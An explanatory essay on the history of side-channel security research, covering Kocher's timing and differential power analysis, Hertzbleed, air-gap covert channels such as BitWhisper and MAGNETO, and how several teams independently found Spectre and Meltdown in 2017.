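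Paul Kocher told Yost he was struck that so many specialists had missed the leak, though he didn't say the leak itself surprised him. He thought they had missed it because each considered only their own part of the work. One person designs the algorithm, another writes the software and a third designs the chip. Kocher knew a little about each.

Stanford Magazine's *The Sheriff of Cyber City* (2011) dates the experiment to 1997 and reports that Kocher and his only employee extracted a card's secret code within weeks, using less than $300 of equipment. In this version he bought parts at Radio Shack, and had wondered beforehand whether one could find the code by "listening through the door". Both accounts are recollections, but in both he had the idea before he had the equipment. The 1996 paper is better evidence, because in it he had already mentioned changes in power consumption as a possible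 leak. The idea may not have been entirely his own, since within a day of his 1995 message another participant in the discussion had suggested measuring the current going into a chip.

Kocher's approach also involves some search. In a 2008 interview with the trade publication GCN, he compared security work to biology, where the researcher doesn't know how a living system works but can see how it reacts to a stimulus. Connecting an oscilloscope to a card to see what shows up is an experiment of this kind, but it is closer to insight because he expected something to show up.

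### Why averaging works

An expert can read some of a card's activity directly from a trace, the record of its current over time. Differential power analysis, the more powerful method, picks out effects too small to see. Kocher developed it with Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun.

Suppose a chip draws slightly more current when one bit inside it is 1 than when it is 0. The chip's other activity and measurement error hide the difference in any single trace of the current, so the researcher records many traces while the chip processes different messages. The researcher then guesses a small part of the key and works out what the bit would have been each time if the guess were right. The researcher sorts the traces into two piles by that predicted value and averages each pile.

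Averaging removes most of the noise, because both piles contain much the same mixture of it. If the guess was right, one average stays slightly higher at the moments when the chip handles that bit. A wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random, so the two averages are nearly identical. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, so using a hundred times as many makes it ten times smaller without shrinking the difference caused by the bit.

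In *Introduction to differential power analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) give figures from a card whose key they knew. They measured power at the same moment in each of 4,000 traces. The readings averaged 116.9 units when a particular bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, and typically strayed about 10 units from those averages. Guessing the bit from one reading would be only a little better than tossing a coin. But with about 2,000 traces for each value of the bit, chance would typically shift the gap between the averages by only about a third of a unit, so a gap of 5 units is far too large to be chance.

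Power analysis is a serious problem for the view that luck finds most leaks. In the original paper, *Differential Power Analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun measured an effect of about 40 millionths of an amp, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at the same moment. Someone could have watched such traces on a screen for years without noticing it. The effect appears only after someone sorts the traces by a guess about the key, and nobody does that by accident.

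### The effect on the smartcard industry

Kocher (1998) reported in *Differential Power Analysis*, a June message to a cryptography mailing list, that his company had tried the attack on many smartcards and found all of them vulnerable. He did not believe any card on the market was immune. By the time of the 1999 paper, the team had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

Kocher did not choose when to announce the attack. Several of his clients knew about it, and he was still wondering whom else to tell when an Australian newspaper printed enough for a capable reader to work it out. In Stanford Magazine's tidier account, the manufacturers were ready to announce a fix when the news leaked. Anderson writes in *Side Channels* that the discovery delayed the use of smartcards in banking by two or three years while people worked on defences. He counts it among the few side-channel attacks that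 have caused losses of billions of dollars. Kocher's company had patented many of the best defences. After it sued Visa and settled, the main chipmakers took out licences and eventually made around 10 billion licensed chips a year.

The discovery also made searching much easier. Kocher and colleagues pointed out that the method locates the leaking moments by itself, requires little or no knowledge of the product, and can run automatically. Anyone who had the test could apply it to one device after another, and by 2011 researchers had broken hundreds of devices. One insight therefore produced a great many finds, almost all of them variants, that individually look like the results of search.

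### What other people already knew

Kuhn, then a computer science student in Germany, replied to Kocher on the day of the 1995 announcement that earlier publications on computer security had already documented such timing pitfalls, especially for password checks like the toy lock above. About a year earlier, somebody had used timing to attack a secret algorithm on a European pay-television card. The attack appeared on a specialist mailing list but never in a scientific journal, and the manufacturer replaced the algorithm in its next generation of cards. Kuhn ranked timing leaks among the top three mistakes that smartcard programmers still made. He also mentioned leaks through the processor's current, two and a half years before Kocher announced differential power analysis.

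According to Anderson, smartcard makers already knew in the 1980s that a card's power supply could leak secrets, and they patented ways to prevent it. Pay-television hackers and some government agencies appear to have known by the early 1990s that they could learn something by measuring a card's current. Another participant in the 1995 discussion had heard that DigiCash, an electronic-money company, had known about timing attacks for a while and had tried to make its calculations take constant time.

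These claims differ in strength. The patents are dated, and Kuhn wrote his message on the day of the announcement, before anyone could have adjusted the story to fit later events. The DigiCash report is hearsay. There is very little evidence about what the intelligence agencies knew. A senior NSA mathematician told Stanford Magazine that having an outside expert demonstrate such attacks was "extremely beneficial" to the Defense Department, but that would be true whether or not the agency already knew about them.

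It was already known that timing and current could leak secrets, but Kocher showed how widely those leaks could be exploited. The pay-television attack worked on one algorithm and became useless when the manufacturer dropped it, whereas his timing attack applied to the main public-key systems then in use. The contrast is greater for power analysis. Tom Perry, a hardware engineer who joined the 1995 discussion, thought that somebody who knew a card's design intimately might be able to follow its program through its changing current, on a budget of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Kocher's team added statistics, which let them exploit the same physical effect without knowing the design, using equipment that cost a few hundred dollars.

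The state of the cards in 1998 supports the same conclusion. None of those that Kocher's company tested resisted power analysis, and some should have if their makers had understood since the 1980s what the current could reveal. The makers may have understood the danger and decided that protection wasn't worth the cost, but Anderson writes that the industry "had not anticipated this attack".

Fault attacks developed in a similar way. In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn reported that they could break many smartcards by briefly disturbing the power or clock signal. A year later Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed mathematically that a random error could compromise several public-key systems. For one common way of computing RSA signatures, a single faulty result is enough to expose the key. People already knew how to cause errors in a card, and the three theorists worked out how much an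 error could reveal.

John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier, David Wagner and Chris Hall generalised further by treating all these leaks as one subject. Their *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000), first presented in 1998, built on Kocher's work to introduce side-channel cryptanalysis, which uses data from a cipher's implementation to break it, and applied it to three ciphers in three ways. Researchers could then look at any new device and ask what else about it varied with the key.

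Without Kocher, these attacks would probably have been found a few years later rather than decades later, because Kuhn knew about both leaks in 1995 and had the right skills. Kocher told Yost he assumes others would eventually have found some of what he came across. He estimated that when he started, only a handful of people outside government could program, knew some hardware and followed the research on ciphers. He also warned that interviews like his leave out the many ideas that failed, and he credited luck with putting him at Stanford as the internet took off. The discovery still took insight, but that insight was less rare than the cheap oscilloscope story suggests.

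### Hertzbleed: power turned back into time

The standard defence against timing attacks is to make a computation take the same time whatever the data. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, recommended this on the day of Kocher's announcement. In practice, programmers try to make the software go through the same steps for every key, so that it always uses the same number of clock cycles. Hertzbleed, which Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues made public in June 2022, undermines the assumption that equal numbers of cycles take equal time.

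Modern processors raise and lower their clock speed to stay within power and heat limits. Power consumption depends partly on the data, as Kocher's team had shown, so the clock speed can depend on the data too. A program may then take the same number of cycles for two different keys but finish sooner with one than the other. Attackers once had to attach equipment to the machine to exploit the difference in power, but they may now be able to detect it remotely by timing the program. Wang and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments on several Intel desktop and laptop processors, and Intel said it affects all of the company's processors.

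Hertzbleed could have come from insight or from a puzzling measurement, and we can't determine which from the logic of the finished attack. The case for insight looks strong because both halves of the argument were public well before 2022. Specialists had known since 1998 that power consumption depends on the data being processed. Security researchers were also looking at clock control by 2017, when Adrian Tang, Simha Sethumadhavan and Salvatore Stolfo used it for CLKscrew, a fault attack on a phone. In principle, somebody could have combined the two facts without running an experiment. But the same result could also have come from noticing, for instance, that the running time of a supposedly constant-time program kept changing.

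More than one team seems to have discovered the vulnerability. According to Digital Trends' *Vulnerability steals data from Intel and AMD CPUs*, a team at Intel found it first, during internal investigations. If the two teams worked separately, any good group could probably have come up with the necessary ideas by then. Similarly, Kocher and a researcher at Google found Spectre independently of each other.

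Generalisation again followed quickly. The Hertzbleed website lists a second paper by May 2023, along with *Hot Pixels*, a study of leaks through frequency, power and temperature in graphics processors and Arm chips. Temperature had also come up in 1995, when a reader asked Kocher on the day of his announcement whether he had considered measuring the heat of a processor's casing. Kocher said no and asked whether the effect was large enough to measure. Another participant replied that it was, but probably too slow to show anything shorter than about a tenth of a second.

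## The case for search: channels out of air-gapped computers

In 2015, twenty years after the online discussion of Kocher's announcement, Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel did use heat to send data from one computer to another beside it, with no cable or network between them. The channel, which they called BitWhisper, carried only one to eight bits an hour. The group had tried radio the year before and went on to sound and light the year after. It was working through the parts of an ordinary computer, checking whether software could make each one give off a signal that a nearby device could detect. Nothing about BitWhisper suggests that it came from a puzzling measurement or a new theory.

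The strongest case for search starts from this series. On this view, anyone can list in advance where physical leaks might be by listing the parts of a machine, the media that can carry a signal, and the devices that can receive it. The physics has been in textbooks for generations, so it takes no great insight to suppose that a given part emits something. Anyone who then tries the entries one by one will find leaks at a steady rate without needing luck.

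All these leaks are covert channels, because hostile software on the isolated computer sends the data on purpose. A researcher can test such a channel almost perfectly by controlling both the sender and the receiver, choosing the message, and counting how many bits arrive correctly. Kocher, by contrast, had to work out how a secret key would affect his measurements before he could recognise it in them. Testing a covert channel doesn't require that step, so we should expect search to do unusually well here.

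### One component after another

Kuhn and Anderson showed in 1998 that software could make a computer's video cable transmit radio signals, and a free program from 2001 used the same effect to play music on a cheap radio in the room. But few people had tried the computer's other components when Guri began this work in 2014 as a doctoral student. He exaggerated when he recalled, in a 2018 *Wired* profile, that everyone discussed how attackers break into isolated networks but "no one was talking about getting the information out". He also said the work kept his interest partly because it meant considering how every component might serve as a transmitter.

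The group's *Fansmitter* (2016) lists the known channels out of air-gapped computers in a table arranged by medium. The acoustic ones are marked as needing speakers, which many secure sites forbid. The last row is the new channel, which uses the computer's cooling fans instead of speakers. The group may have made the table after having the idea, and anybody who has heard a fan speed up could have had the idea by chance. But chance is a poor explanation for all four papers the group released between June and August 2016, on fans, hard drives, screens and USB connections.

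Researchers elsewhere have worked the same way. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) call USB "a natural interface to examine" because it carries both power and data and often stays available on isolated machines. They too include a table of earlier channels, listing the signal source, data rate and receiver of each, and add a row for their own. In 2023 Choi published CASPER, which uses the small speaker on a computer's motherboard. Guri published EL-GRILLO, which uses the motherboard's buzzer, the same year, according to his publication list at the Science of Security Virtual Organization. We don't know whether either group had heard of the other's project. If neither had, the overlap is what one would expect from two groups working through much the same list.

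### Inaudible sound and badBIOS

Researchers were choosing channels by checklist before Guri's series. In *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air*, first published in a journal in November 2013, Hanspach and Goetz (2014) began with four requirements. The hardware had to be able to send or receive a physical signal, be usable by ordinary programs, not count as a communication device under any security policy, and work without attracting attention. Speakers and microphones met all four.

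Hanspach and Goetz, who worked at the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE, adapted an underwater communication system to laptops. A research department of the German armed forces had already built the system, which sent data by sound, as underwater networks normally do, because sea water absorbs radio waves. The laptops sent about 20 bits a second over 8.2 metres using sound too high for people to hear, and reached 19.7 metres with sound slightly lower in pitch. With five laptops, the researchers also passed messages from one machine to the next. They had considered the requirements in general but tested only one medium, so the search was very short and most of the work was engineering.

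A few days before the paper came out, the press reported an alleged accidental discovery of the same channel. Goodin (2013), in *Meet "badBIOS," the mysterious Mac and PC malware that jumps airgaps*, wrote that three years earlier the security consultant Dragos Ruiu had seen his laptop update its own firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. Ruiu came to believe he had found malicious software whose copies communicated through speakers and microphones when the computers had no other connection. If he was right, someone had found and used the channel before the academics published.

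Nobody has confirmed the badBIOS reports. Malwarebytes' *badBIOS* (2013) noted that no one had reviewed Ruiu's analysis and that his claims were neither proven nor disproven. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Computers can covertly communicate via audio signals* (2013), Hanspach doubted that badBIOS existed in the form the press had described. His experiment showed only that covert communication by sound was possible. The news can't have prompted it, because his journal paper came out too soon afterwards to have been written and reviewed in that time. The badBIOS reports are therefore not reliable evidence for luck.

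### How the count grew

*Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a survey of the field, lists 34 channels out of air-gapped computers, 25 of them from Guri's own group. Nine use radio waves, nine use sound, six use light and four use magnetic fields. Power lines, heat and vibration account for two each.

The group's own list, which the forum user Nytro reposted in *Air-Gap Research Page* in about the autumn of 2017, has ten channels, with one from 2014, two from 2015, four from 2016 and three from 2017. By February 2018, when the group announced the magnetic channel MAGNETO, *Wired* put the total at a dozen. Later additions included MOSQUITO (sound) in 2018, PowerHammer (power lines) and HOTSPOT (heat) in 2019, AIR-FI (radio) in 2020, LANTENNA (radio from network cables) in 2021, and AirKeyLogger and EL-GRILLO in 2023. According to Kaspersky's *New ways data can be stolen from air-gapped systems*, Guri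 published *RAMBO*, a radio channel, and *PIXHELL Attack*, an acoustic one, within four days of each other in September 2024.

The group found about three channels a year in its first four years and about two a year after that. A search of a fixed list should slow down as the list runs out, but this drop is too small to show that, and the group's size or interests may have changed.

The order in which the group took up new media is more informative: radio in 2014, heat in 2015, sound and light in 2016, magnetism in 2018, and power lines and vibration by 2021. Its later channels use media from this list. Guri's *SmartAttack* (2025) is new mainly in its receiver, a smartwatch. New media seem to have nearly run out, so most recent finds are variants that use new parts or receivers. New parts and receivers keep turning up, partly because manufacturers keep making devices with more sensors.

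The total also depends on what counts as one channel. GSMem in 2015, AIR-FI in 2020 and RAMBO in 2024 all generate radio signals from a computer's memory or its connection to the processor. The survey counts them as three channels, but they would be one if channels were counted by component and medium. The number of named channels has therefore grown partly because more papers have been published on the same kind of channel.

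Other groups have made the largest recent advances. Both *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) and *TrojPix*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Shandong University, use radio signals from video cables.

### What the channels can carry

Five channels from different years show how widely the results vary.

| Channel | Medium | Reported data rate | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper, 2015 | Heat | 1–8 bits an hour | A computer alongside |
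| *Fansmitter*, 2016 | Sound | About 15–20 bits a minute | 8 metres |
| *TEMPEST-LoRa*, 2025 | Radio | Up to 21,600 bits a second | Up to 87.5 metres |
| TrojPix, 2026 | Radio | Up to 8.1 million bits a second | Up to 208 metres |
| SPECTER, 2026 | USB power | 0.2–1 bit a second | An attached phone, or within sight |

The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026) points out that the Shandong team measured the highest rate and the longest range separately, and that outside the laboratory a receiver would have to cope with walls, shielding and noise.

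All five require hostile software already running on the isolated computer and a receiver close enough to pick up the signal. SPECTER also requires administrator rights, while TrojPix works without special privileges.

### Discovery or demonstration?

Physicists could have predicted every one of these signals, and the security idea was not new either. The NSA had a code word, TEAPOT, for emissions that an adversary provokes on purpose, and the term appears in a document the agency partly declassified in 1999. In at least one case, earlier researchers had proposed the same channel. The abstract of Guri's CTRL-ALT-LED (2019), in the research archive CPS-VO, credits Loughry and Umphress with suggesting in 2002 that a keyboard's lights could send data. CTRL-ALT-LED tested the idea with modern equipment.

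One could reasonably conclude that this literature contains hardly any discoveries. Someone else had usually noticed the effect and seen why it mattered before the Ben-Gurion group demonstrated it and extended it to new hardware components. Eran Tromer, who worked on acoustic leaks, told *Wired* that the group had "made a tour de force of demonstrating" how malicious code can get secrets out.

But a demonstration can tell experts something they didn't know, such as whether a signal they agree exists can carry a password across a room. According to Scientific American's *Computers Can Be Hacked Using High-Frequency Sound*, people had suggested covert networking by sound before Hanspach and Goetz's experiment, but most experts thought it improbable. Organisations sometimes put sensitive computers inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and Guri described this as the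 simple solution to the earlier channels. In MAGNETO, his magnetic signal passed through the metal. An electrical engineer could have predicted that, but the people who relied on the cages apparently hadn't thought about it.

A sensible test of whether a result is a discovery is how much it changed what a well-informed person would expect. By that standard, the inaudible network and MAGNETO come closer to discoveries than most of the series. A channel that uses one more kind of indicator light, at a similar data rate, changes very little. The series contains many more results of this kind than of the first, which is what a search through known possibilities would produce.

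This weakens the case for search as a general account of discovery. Nearly everyone would have expected this search to succeed, so its success doesn't show how well search would work where no one knows the relevant effect, as with speculative execution before 2017. Someone also had to think of the list of parts to try. Once researchers had asked whether software could make one computer part transmit, they could check dozens of others, but they didn't arrive at the original question by trying many candidates.

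We also can't tell how productive the search was, because we don't know how many parts the group tried without success. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *How a Memory Card Can Be Used to Steal Data* (2020) credits Guri with leading "tens of research projects" on such leaks by the end of 2020. That may be loose wording, or it may include failed attempts. Choi and colleagues are unusually open about failures and report device configurations in which they received no signal, although these are failures of one channel, not of whole ideas. Without the number of failed attempts, the 25 channels could mean either that such leaks are common or that the group put in a great deal of unrecorded effort.

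A search that seems finished can still be incomplete, because trying a component once shows that it leaks but reveals little about how much it could leak with a better method. The video cable is an example. Kuhn and Anderson used it in 1998, and Guri's group used it in 2014 for its first channel, AirHopper, which sent up to 60 bytes a second to a phone seven metres away. Twelve years later, TrojPix reached a peak almost 17,000 times as fast. Part of the gain may come from a better receiver, but anyone who had crossed video cables off the list in 2014 would still have badly underestimated how much they could leak.

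### Practical use

The main objection to this research is that few of the channels would be useful to a real spy. An attacker who can infect an isolated computer and place a receiver beside it has already done most of the hard work, and may have an easier way to remove the data. Many of the signals are also very slow or easily disturbed. In the radio version of SPECTER, the antenna touched the cable, and the transmission can set off visible notifications on the computer. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that earlier radio channels rarely combined speed, range and concealment, which limited their practical use. Tromer also questioned the Ben-Gurion experiments because the group often tested consumer computers, which are more vulnerable than the stripped-down machines that high-security organisations use.

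Researchers have answers to some of these objections. Infection is a realistic assumption, because Stuxnet reached isolated computers in Iran and agent.btz infected classified Pentagon networks. A slow channel can be enough if the secret is short. At SPECTER's lowest rate, a 128-bit encryption key would take about eleven minutes, and *Wired* calculated that MAGNETO's slowest rate would deliver a 4,096-bit key in a little over an hour. BitWhisper, however, would need at least 16 hours for the 128-bit key. Fraunhofer FKIE defended its experiment as a way to raise awareness and lead to countermeasures before criminals had such tools. Hanspach thought in 2013 that what sounded like science fiction might be real in five years.

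Eight years later, ESET (2021), a security company, reviewed all 17 known sets of malicious software built to attack air-gapped networks and found no actual or suspected case of a covert physical signal. Every one used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET called the laboratory methods "theoretical" and advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later campaign, based on ESET's research, in which a group called GoldenJackal stole information from isolated government systems in Europe on at least three occasions, again using USB drives.

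The nearest thing to a known exception is Cottonmouth, a radio transmitter hidden in USB equipment and listed in an NSA catalogue that leaked in 2013. It could communicate with software on an isolated computer, so a spy who planted one would not need to send signals through the computer's own parts, such as its fan.

ESET's evidence has a serious limitation, which the company acknowledges. Security firms learn about new malicious software largely from reports their products send back, and air-gapped computers send none. Several of the 17 sets had operated for years before anyone exposed them. A covert signal would probably be harder to notice than an infected USB drive, since it leaves no physical object for an investigator to find. The record makes frequent use of these channels by spies unlikely, but it can't rule out occasional use by a capable intelligence agency. The simplest explanation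 for the channels' absence from the record is that USB drives still work and move far more data than signals from a cooling fan.

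## Spectre and Meltdown: why several teams found them in 2017

Guri's group could work through the parts of a computer because everyone expected each part to give off some signal, but almost nobody thought speculative execution would leak secrets, including most of the people who later showed that it did. Yet in 2017 four groups found Spectre, Meltdown or both: Jann Horn, working alone at Google; a group around Paul Kocher; the German company Cyberus Technology; and a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria. Anders Fogh, a Danish researcher at the security firm G Data, came very close to doing the same.

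Spectre and Meltdown both exploit the traces that discarded instructions leave in the cache. In a Spectre attack, a hostile program makes the processor guess wrongly what another program will do next, so that the other program briefly handles secret data in a way it wasn't written to. In a Meltdown attack, the hostile program reads the forbidden memory itself. Affected processors check whether the program has permission, but they let its next instructions use the data before the check takes effect. The processor then discards the results, but those instructions have already loaded something into the cache, and the hostile program can work out the secret data from which part of memory was loaded. An ordinary program could use Meltdown to read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and through it usually everything else in the machine's memory.

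### Fogh's negative result

Fogh and Daniel Gruss, a researcher at Graz, got to know each other because they kept doing the same work. In February 2016 both were using processor timing to locate the kernel in memory. Operating systems place the kernel at a random address to make other attacks harder, and several groups had found ways to defeat this. Their attacks revealed the kernel's location but none of its contents.

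Gruss (2018) recounts in *Transient Execution Attacks* that he and Fogh shared a hotel room at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, on 3 August 2016 and discussed whether something like Meltdown might exist. They concluded that somebody would have found such a large bug long ago. The Taipei Times reported in January 2018 that Gruss also thought the chipmakers would have caught such a glaring hole in testing. On 4 August, Fogh and Gruss (2016) told the conference in *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR* that "CPU design is security relevant".

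Fogh kept returning to the idea. In November he raised it with Michael Schwarz, another member of the Graz team. Schwarz recalled replying that Intel could not possibly have made such a big mistake.

Fogh recounts in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018) that he made the connection to speculative execution around the turn of the year. Frustrated with looking for covert channels inside processors by hand, he had automated the search, and he wrote many slides on speculative execution for a talk about that work. He first thought it offered another way to locate the kernel, but soon saw that it might also reveal the kernel's contents. He didn't believe this would work, and says he continued largely because a friend encouraged him in February 2017.

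Fogh did most of this research in his spare time, since his job was helping customers with malware and break-ins. In March he got a first experiment working on his laptop while sitting in the audience at a conference talk. He then offered the idea to the Graz team during a visit, because he knew he would struggle to find time to pursue it alone. They were also busy, and "super skeptical", so they decided to finish their existing projects first. In accounts written within about a year of the visit, Fogh dates it to March and Gruss to 20 April. In July Fogh started again in the evenings, when he had more free time because his climbing partner was injured.

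Fogh published his results in *Negative Result* on 28 July 2017. He reasoned that a program could read the kernel's memory only if four conditions held. The processor had to continue with later instructions after a forbidden read, those instructions had to run before the processor cancelled them, they had to leave a trace in the cache, and the forbidden data had to reach those instructions. He couldn't find a way to test the first three conditions separately, so he tested them together on one Intel processor. Reading a chosen piece of memory afterwards took about 71 clock cycles on average if the cancelled instructions had touched it and about 286 if they hadn't, so the first three conditions held. The fourth seemed to fail, because the processor apparently passed on a zero instead of the forbidden data.

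Fogh reported the failure but wrote that he had opened "a Pandora's box". He was right that discarded instructions left measurable traces and that they kept running even after breaking the rule that separates programs from the kernel. On many Intel processors, he was wrong only about the read returning zero. Horn (2018) also reported seeing zeros under some conditions. He found that his own version stopped working when he added one of Fogh's preparatory steps, and had "no clue why". A small choice in setting up the experiment may therefore have kept Fogh from making the discovery, and we know about it only because he published a failed experiment.

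### How Horn found both flaws

By the time Fogh's post appeared, Horn had already reported both flaws to Intel. He was 22 and worked for Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security holes. He found the flaws partly by chance, partly by inference from published manuals, and partly by reversing a colleague's idea.

According to *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018), Horn began reading Intel's manuals in late April 2017 to check that the hardware could cope with some demanding code he had written, not to look for a flaw in processors. The manuals run to thousands of pages. Few programmers would read them so closely for that purpose, and fewer still would do so while employed, as Horn was, to find security holes.

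Horn inferred the problem from what he read, not from a strange measurement or a crash. He learned from the manuals that when a processor guesses wrong, the data it fetched stays in the cache. He realised that the code he was working on might leak a secret in this way, and then that the problem could reach well beyond that code. The fact he needed was already in print, as advice on making programs run well. In one passage Horn later collected, Intel warns that, with a certain memory setting, data may enter the cache "via the wrong path of a mispredicted branch". Any reader of the manual could have known that wrong guesses affected the cache, but Horn asked what someone could learn from that effect.

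Horn then discussed the problem with a colleague, Felix Wilhelm, who pointed him to research on the branch predictor, the circuit that predicts which instructions the processor will run next. Programs sharing a processor can influence one another's predictions, and Wilhelm and others had used this to locate another program's code in memory. Horn's "big aha moment" was realizing that the technique could be "inverted", so that the attacker's program influenced the other program's predictions instead of learning from them. This became the second form of Spectre, and Horn credits the basic idea to Wilhelm's work. Loughry later made the same kind of reversal with light.

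Turning the idea into a demonstration took a lot of experimentation, because researchers had published only some details of how Intel's predictor worked. Horn wrote up part of that work from memory because, he explained, "we didn't keep a detailed record", so nobody knows how much trial and error it involved. One of his demonstrations read protected memory at around 2,000 bytes a second.

Horn reported Spectre, but not Meltdown, to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June. He had discussed whether a program could simply read the kernel's memory, but "thought that it was unlikely", as Gruss and Fogh had concluded the year before. He later tested it anyway. According to Gruss's timeline, Horn found Meltdown and reported it to Intel on 22 June, five weeks before Fogh's post. The Taipei Times dates both of Horn's discoveries to April, which conflicts with his statement that the first report left Meltdown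 out.

Gruss told Davies that the later teams had clues about where to start, whereas Horn "was working from scratch". Unlike them, Horn had no hint that there was a serious flaw to find, but "from scratch" is generous, because he had plenty of tools and ideas to draw on. He knew the Graz team's research on timing, and his post lists a dozen or so manuals, papers and blog posts that he had used. On 4 May, Gruss (2017) posted a software patch against the kernel-location attacks to a mailing list for Linux developers. Horn (2017) replied the next day, in the same month that he found Spectre.

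Horn found the leak mainly through insight, because he predicted it before he observed it. Chance determined when he read the manuals and may also explain why he was first.

### Hamburg's question

Kocher found Spectre without relying on an odd measurement or a manual. He had recently left a full-time job at the chip technology company Rambus and was studying the trade-off between speed and security. Early in 2017 Mike Hamburg, a researcher at Rambus, asked him whether speculative execution had any security implications. Kocher told this story at a workshop in October 2018, and the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre* records his account.

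Kocher answered the question by analogy with fault attacks on smartcards, which had shown that a secure program can become unsafe if the hardware runs it wrongly. In those attacks somebody has to cause the error, but a processor that guesses makes errors without anyone causing them, so Kocher and colleagues wrote in their slides that the "fault attack hardware is built-in". The processor discards the faulty results, but they might still leak through its many side channels. Anyone who accepts both points should expect something like Spectre before running any tests.

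After two decades of work on timing and power leaks, Kocher was unusually well placed to put the halves together. Asking the question required less experience. Someone could ask it about every feature in a textbook on processor design, which would be a search much like the one Guri's group made through computer parts. There is no record of whether Hamburg had asked about other features first.

### Clues in a Linux patch

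The Graz team discovered Meltdown partly because of other people's behaviour. Its KAISER patch hid the kernel more thoroughly from ordinary programs so that they could no longer locate it. The researchers didn't know that the patch would also stop Meltdown.

Around the start of autumn 2017, Gruss, Schwarz and their colleagues noticed that engineers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working surprisingly hard on KAISER. Linux developers normally explain why they want a change, but some of these engineers didn't. Amazon found that a patch made certain operations take about 400 percent longer, and according to Gruss it still argued that every Linux user should have it. Such a slowdown made no sense if the patch only stopped the fairly minor attacks that KAISER was meant for. "That made it a bit suspicious," Schwarz said. On 27 October Intel contacted the team and asked it to sign off the patch.

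The researchers inferred from the companies' haste that somebody had found a much worse attack that KAISER happened to prevent. This clue was most useful to them because they had written the patch, so they knew exactly what it protected and therefore where to look. On Sunday, 3 December, they tested whether a program could read the kernel's memory, and it could. Schwarz recalled that they first thought they must have made a mistake.

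Cyberus found Meltdown a little earlier, starting from Fogh's July post about his failed attempt. In late November Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer, spent part of an evening with friends in Dresden trying to understand the post. He then went home to test the theory, and by two in the morning he had code that appeared to confirm it, though he remembered thinking that it couldn't be true.

Cyberus and Graz both reported the problem to Intel in early December. About ten days later, Intel told them that Horn and others had already reported it.

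### An outsider's demonstration

The companies and researchers planned to publish early in January 2018, but too many clues were already public. On 27 December Tom Lendacky, an engineer at AMD, said publicly that AMD's processors did not allow speculative access to more privileged data. His statement gave readers a good idea of what the Linux patch was for. On 2 January *The Register*, a technology news site, reported that a design flaw in Intel processors was leaking kernel memory.

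At 08:32 the next morning a Twitter user called @dougallj wrote that he could extract a secret bit from speculative execution. By 11:01 he could read kernel memory. He had also put code online, and the Graz team warned Intel that the flaw probably wouldn't stay secret. The finders published at 23:27, more than twelve hours after the outsider had a working demonstration. That evening the Linux developer Pavel Machek guessed in *KAISER, fun with the CPUs* (2018) that half the people on the kernel mailing list already knew.

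Gruss's timeline doesn't record which clues @dougallj used or how long he had been working, so "rebuilt in hours" may overstate his speed. He also had access to Fogh's post, which set out nearly the whole argument. Still, the contrast with the previous twenty years suggests that the hard part was believing the flaw existed and working out where in the processor to look, because someone who knew both could build a demonstration quickly.

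Hackaday's *spectre and meltdown attackers always have the advantage* (2018) instead attributes the delay to how hard these old weaknesses were to exploit. That explanation fits Fogh's failure in July, but it fits less well with Prescher, who needed one night, and with @dougallj.

### Coincidence or shared groundwork?

The finders differed in how much they owed to one another.

| Finder | What prompted the work | Debt to the other finders | Result |
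|---|---|---|---|
| Fogh | His research on locating the kernel | Talks with the Graz team | Negative result, published 28 July |
| Kocher's group | Hamburg's question | None recorded at the start | Spectre |
| Horn | Reading manuals to check his code | Published work from Graz | Spectre, reported 1 June; Meltdown, 22 June |
| Cyberus | Fogh's post | The main idea | Meltdown, late November |
| Graz | Unexplained work on KAISER | Fogh's idea, and the reaction to Horn's reports | Meltdown, 3 December |

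Cyberus and Graz were not strictly independent. Prescher worked from Fogh's post, and the Graz team had heard the idea from Fogh in person before the companies' response to Horn's reports made it look more plausible. In January 2018, *Spectre and Meltdown*, by Horn, Kocher and colleagues, credited Fogh with contributing ideas to Meltdown. The four groups and Fogh therefore represent three separate starts: Fogh's at the turn of the year, Kocher and Hamburg's early in 2017, and Horn's in late April or May.

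Horn and Kocher seem to have worked independently. In the oral history by Yost and Kocher, Kocher says that each learned of the other's work only while both were keeping it secret for the manufacturers. Gruss's timeline complicates this a little, because it records that on 25 September 2017 Kocher discussed speculative execution at a table with his co-authors Yuval Yarom and Daniel Genkin and with Stefan Mangard of the Graz team. But when the two groups first spoke on 14 December, the Graz researchers were "surprised and confused" to hear about Spectre, and Kocher's group was just as puzzled by Meltdown. These reactions suggest that neither group had passed its idea to the other in September.

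Three independent efforts began within about six months of one another, after some 22 years without any, which looks like a remarkable coincidence. If each had begun at a random moment in those 22 years, the chance of all three falling within six months of one another would be 3r² − 2r³, where r is six months as a fraction of the 22 years. That is about one in 650.

The teams did not find the flaws at random moments. Fogh argues that the discovery was "ripe" because many groups had spent years building up to it. He traces the foundation to research on cache timing around 2005. Later Yarom and Katrina Falkner published an accurate way to tell whether a piece of data was in the cache. In 2013 Ralf Hund, Carsten Willems and Thorsten Holz showed that when a program tries to read the kernel's memory, the processor does much of the work before blocking the attempt. By the end of 2016 other groups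 had shown that it did far more of this work than necessary, and that branch prediction leaked information too. Fogh writes that Meltdown was then "surrounded on all sides", a single gap in an area that many people were studying.

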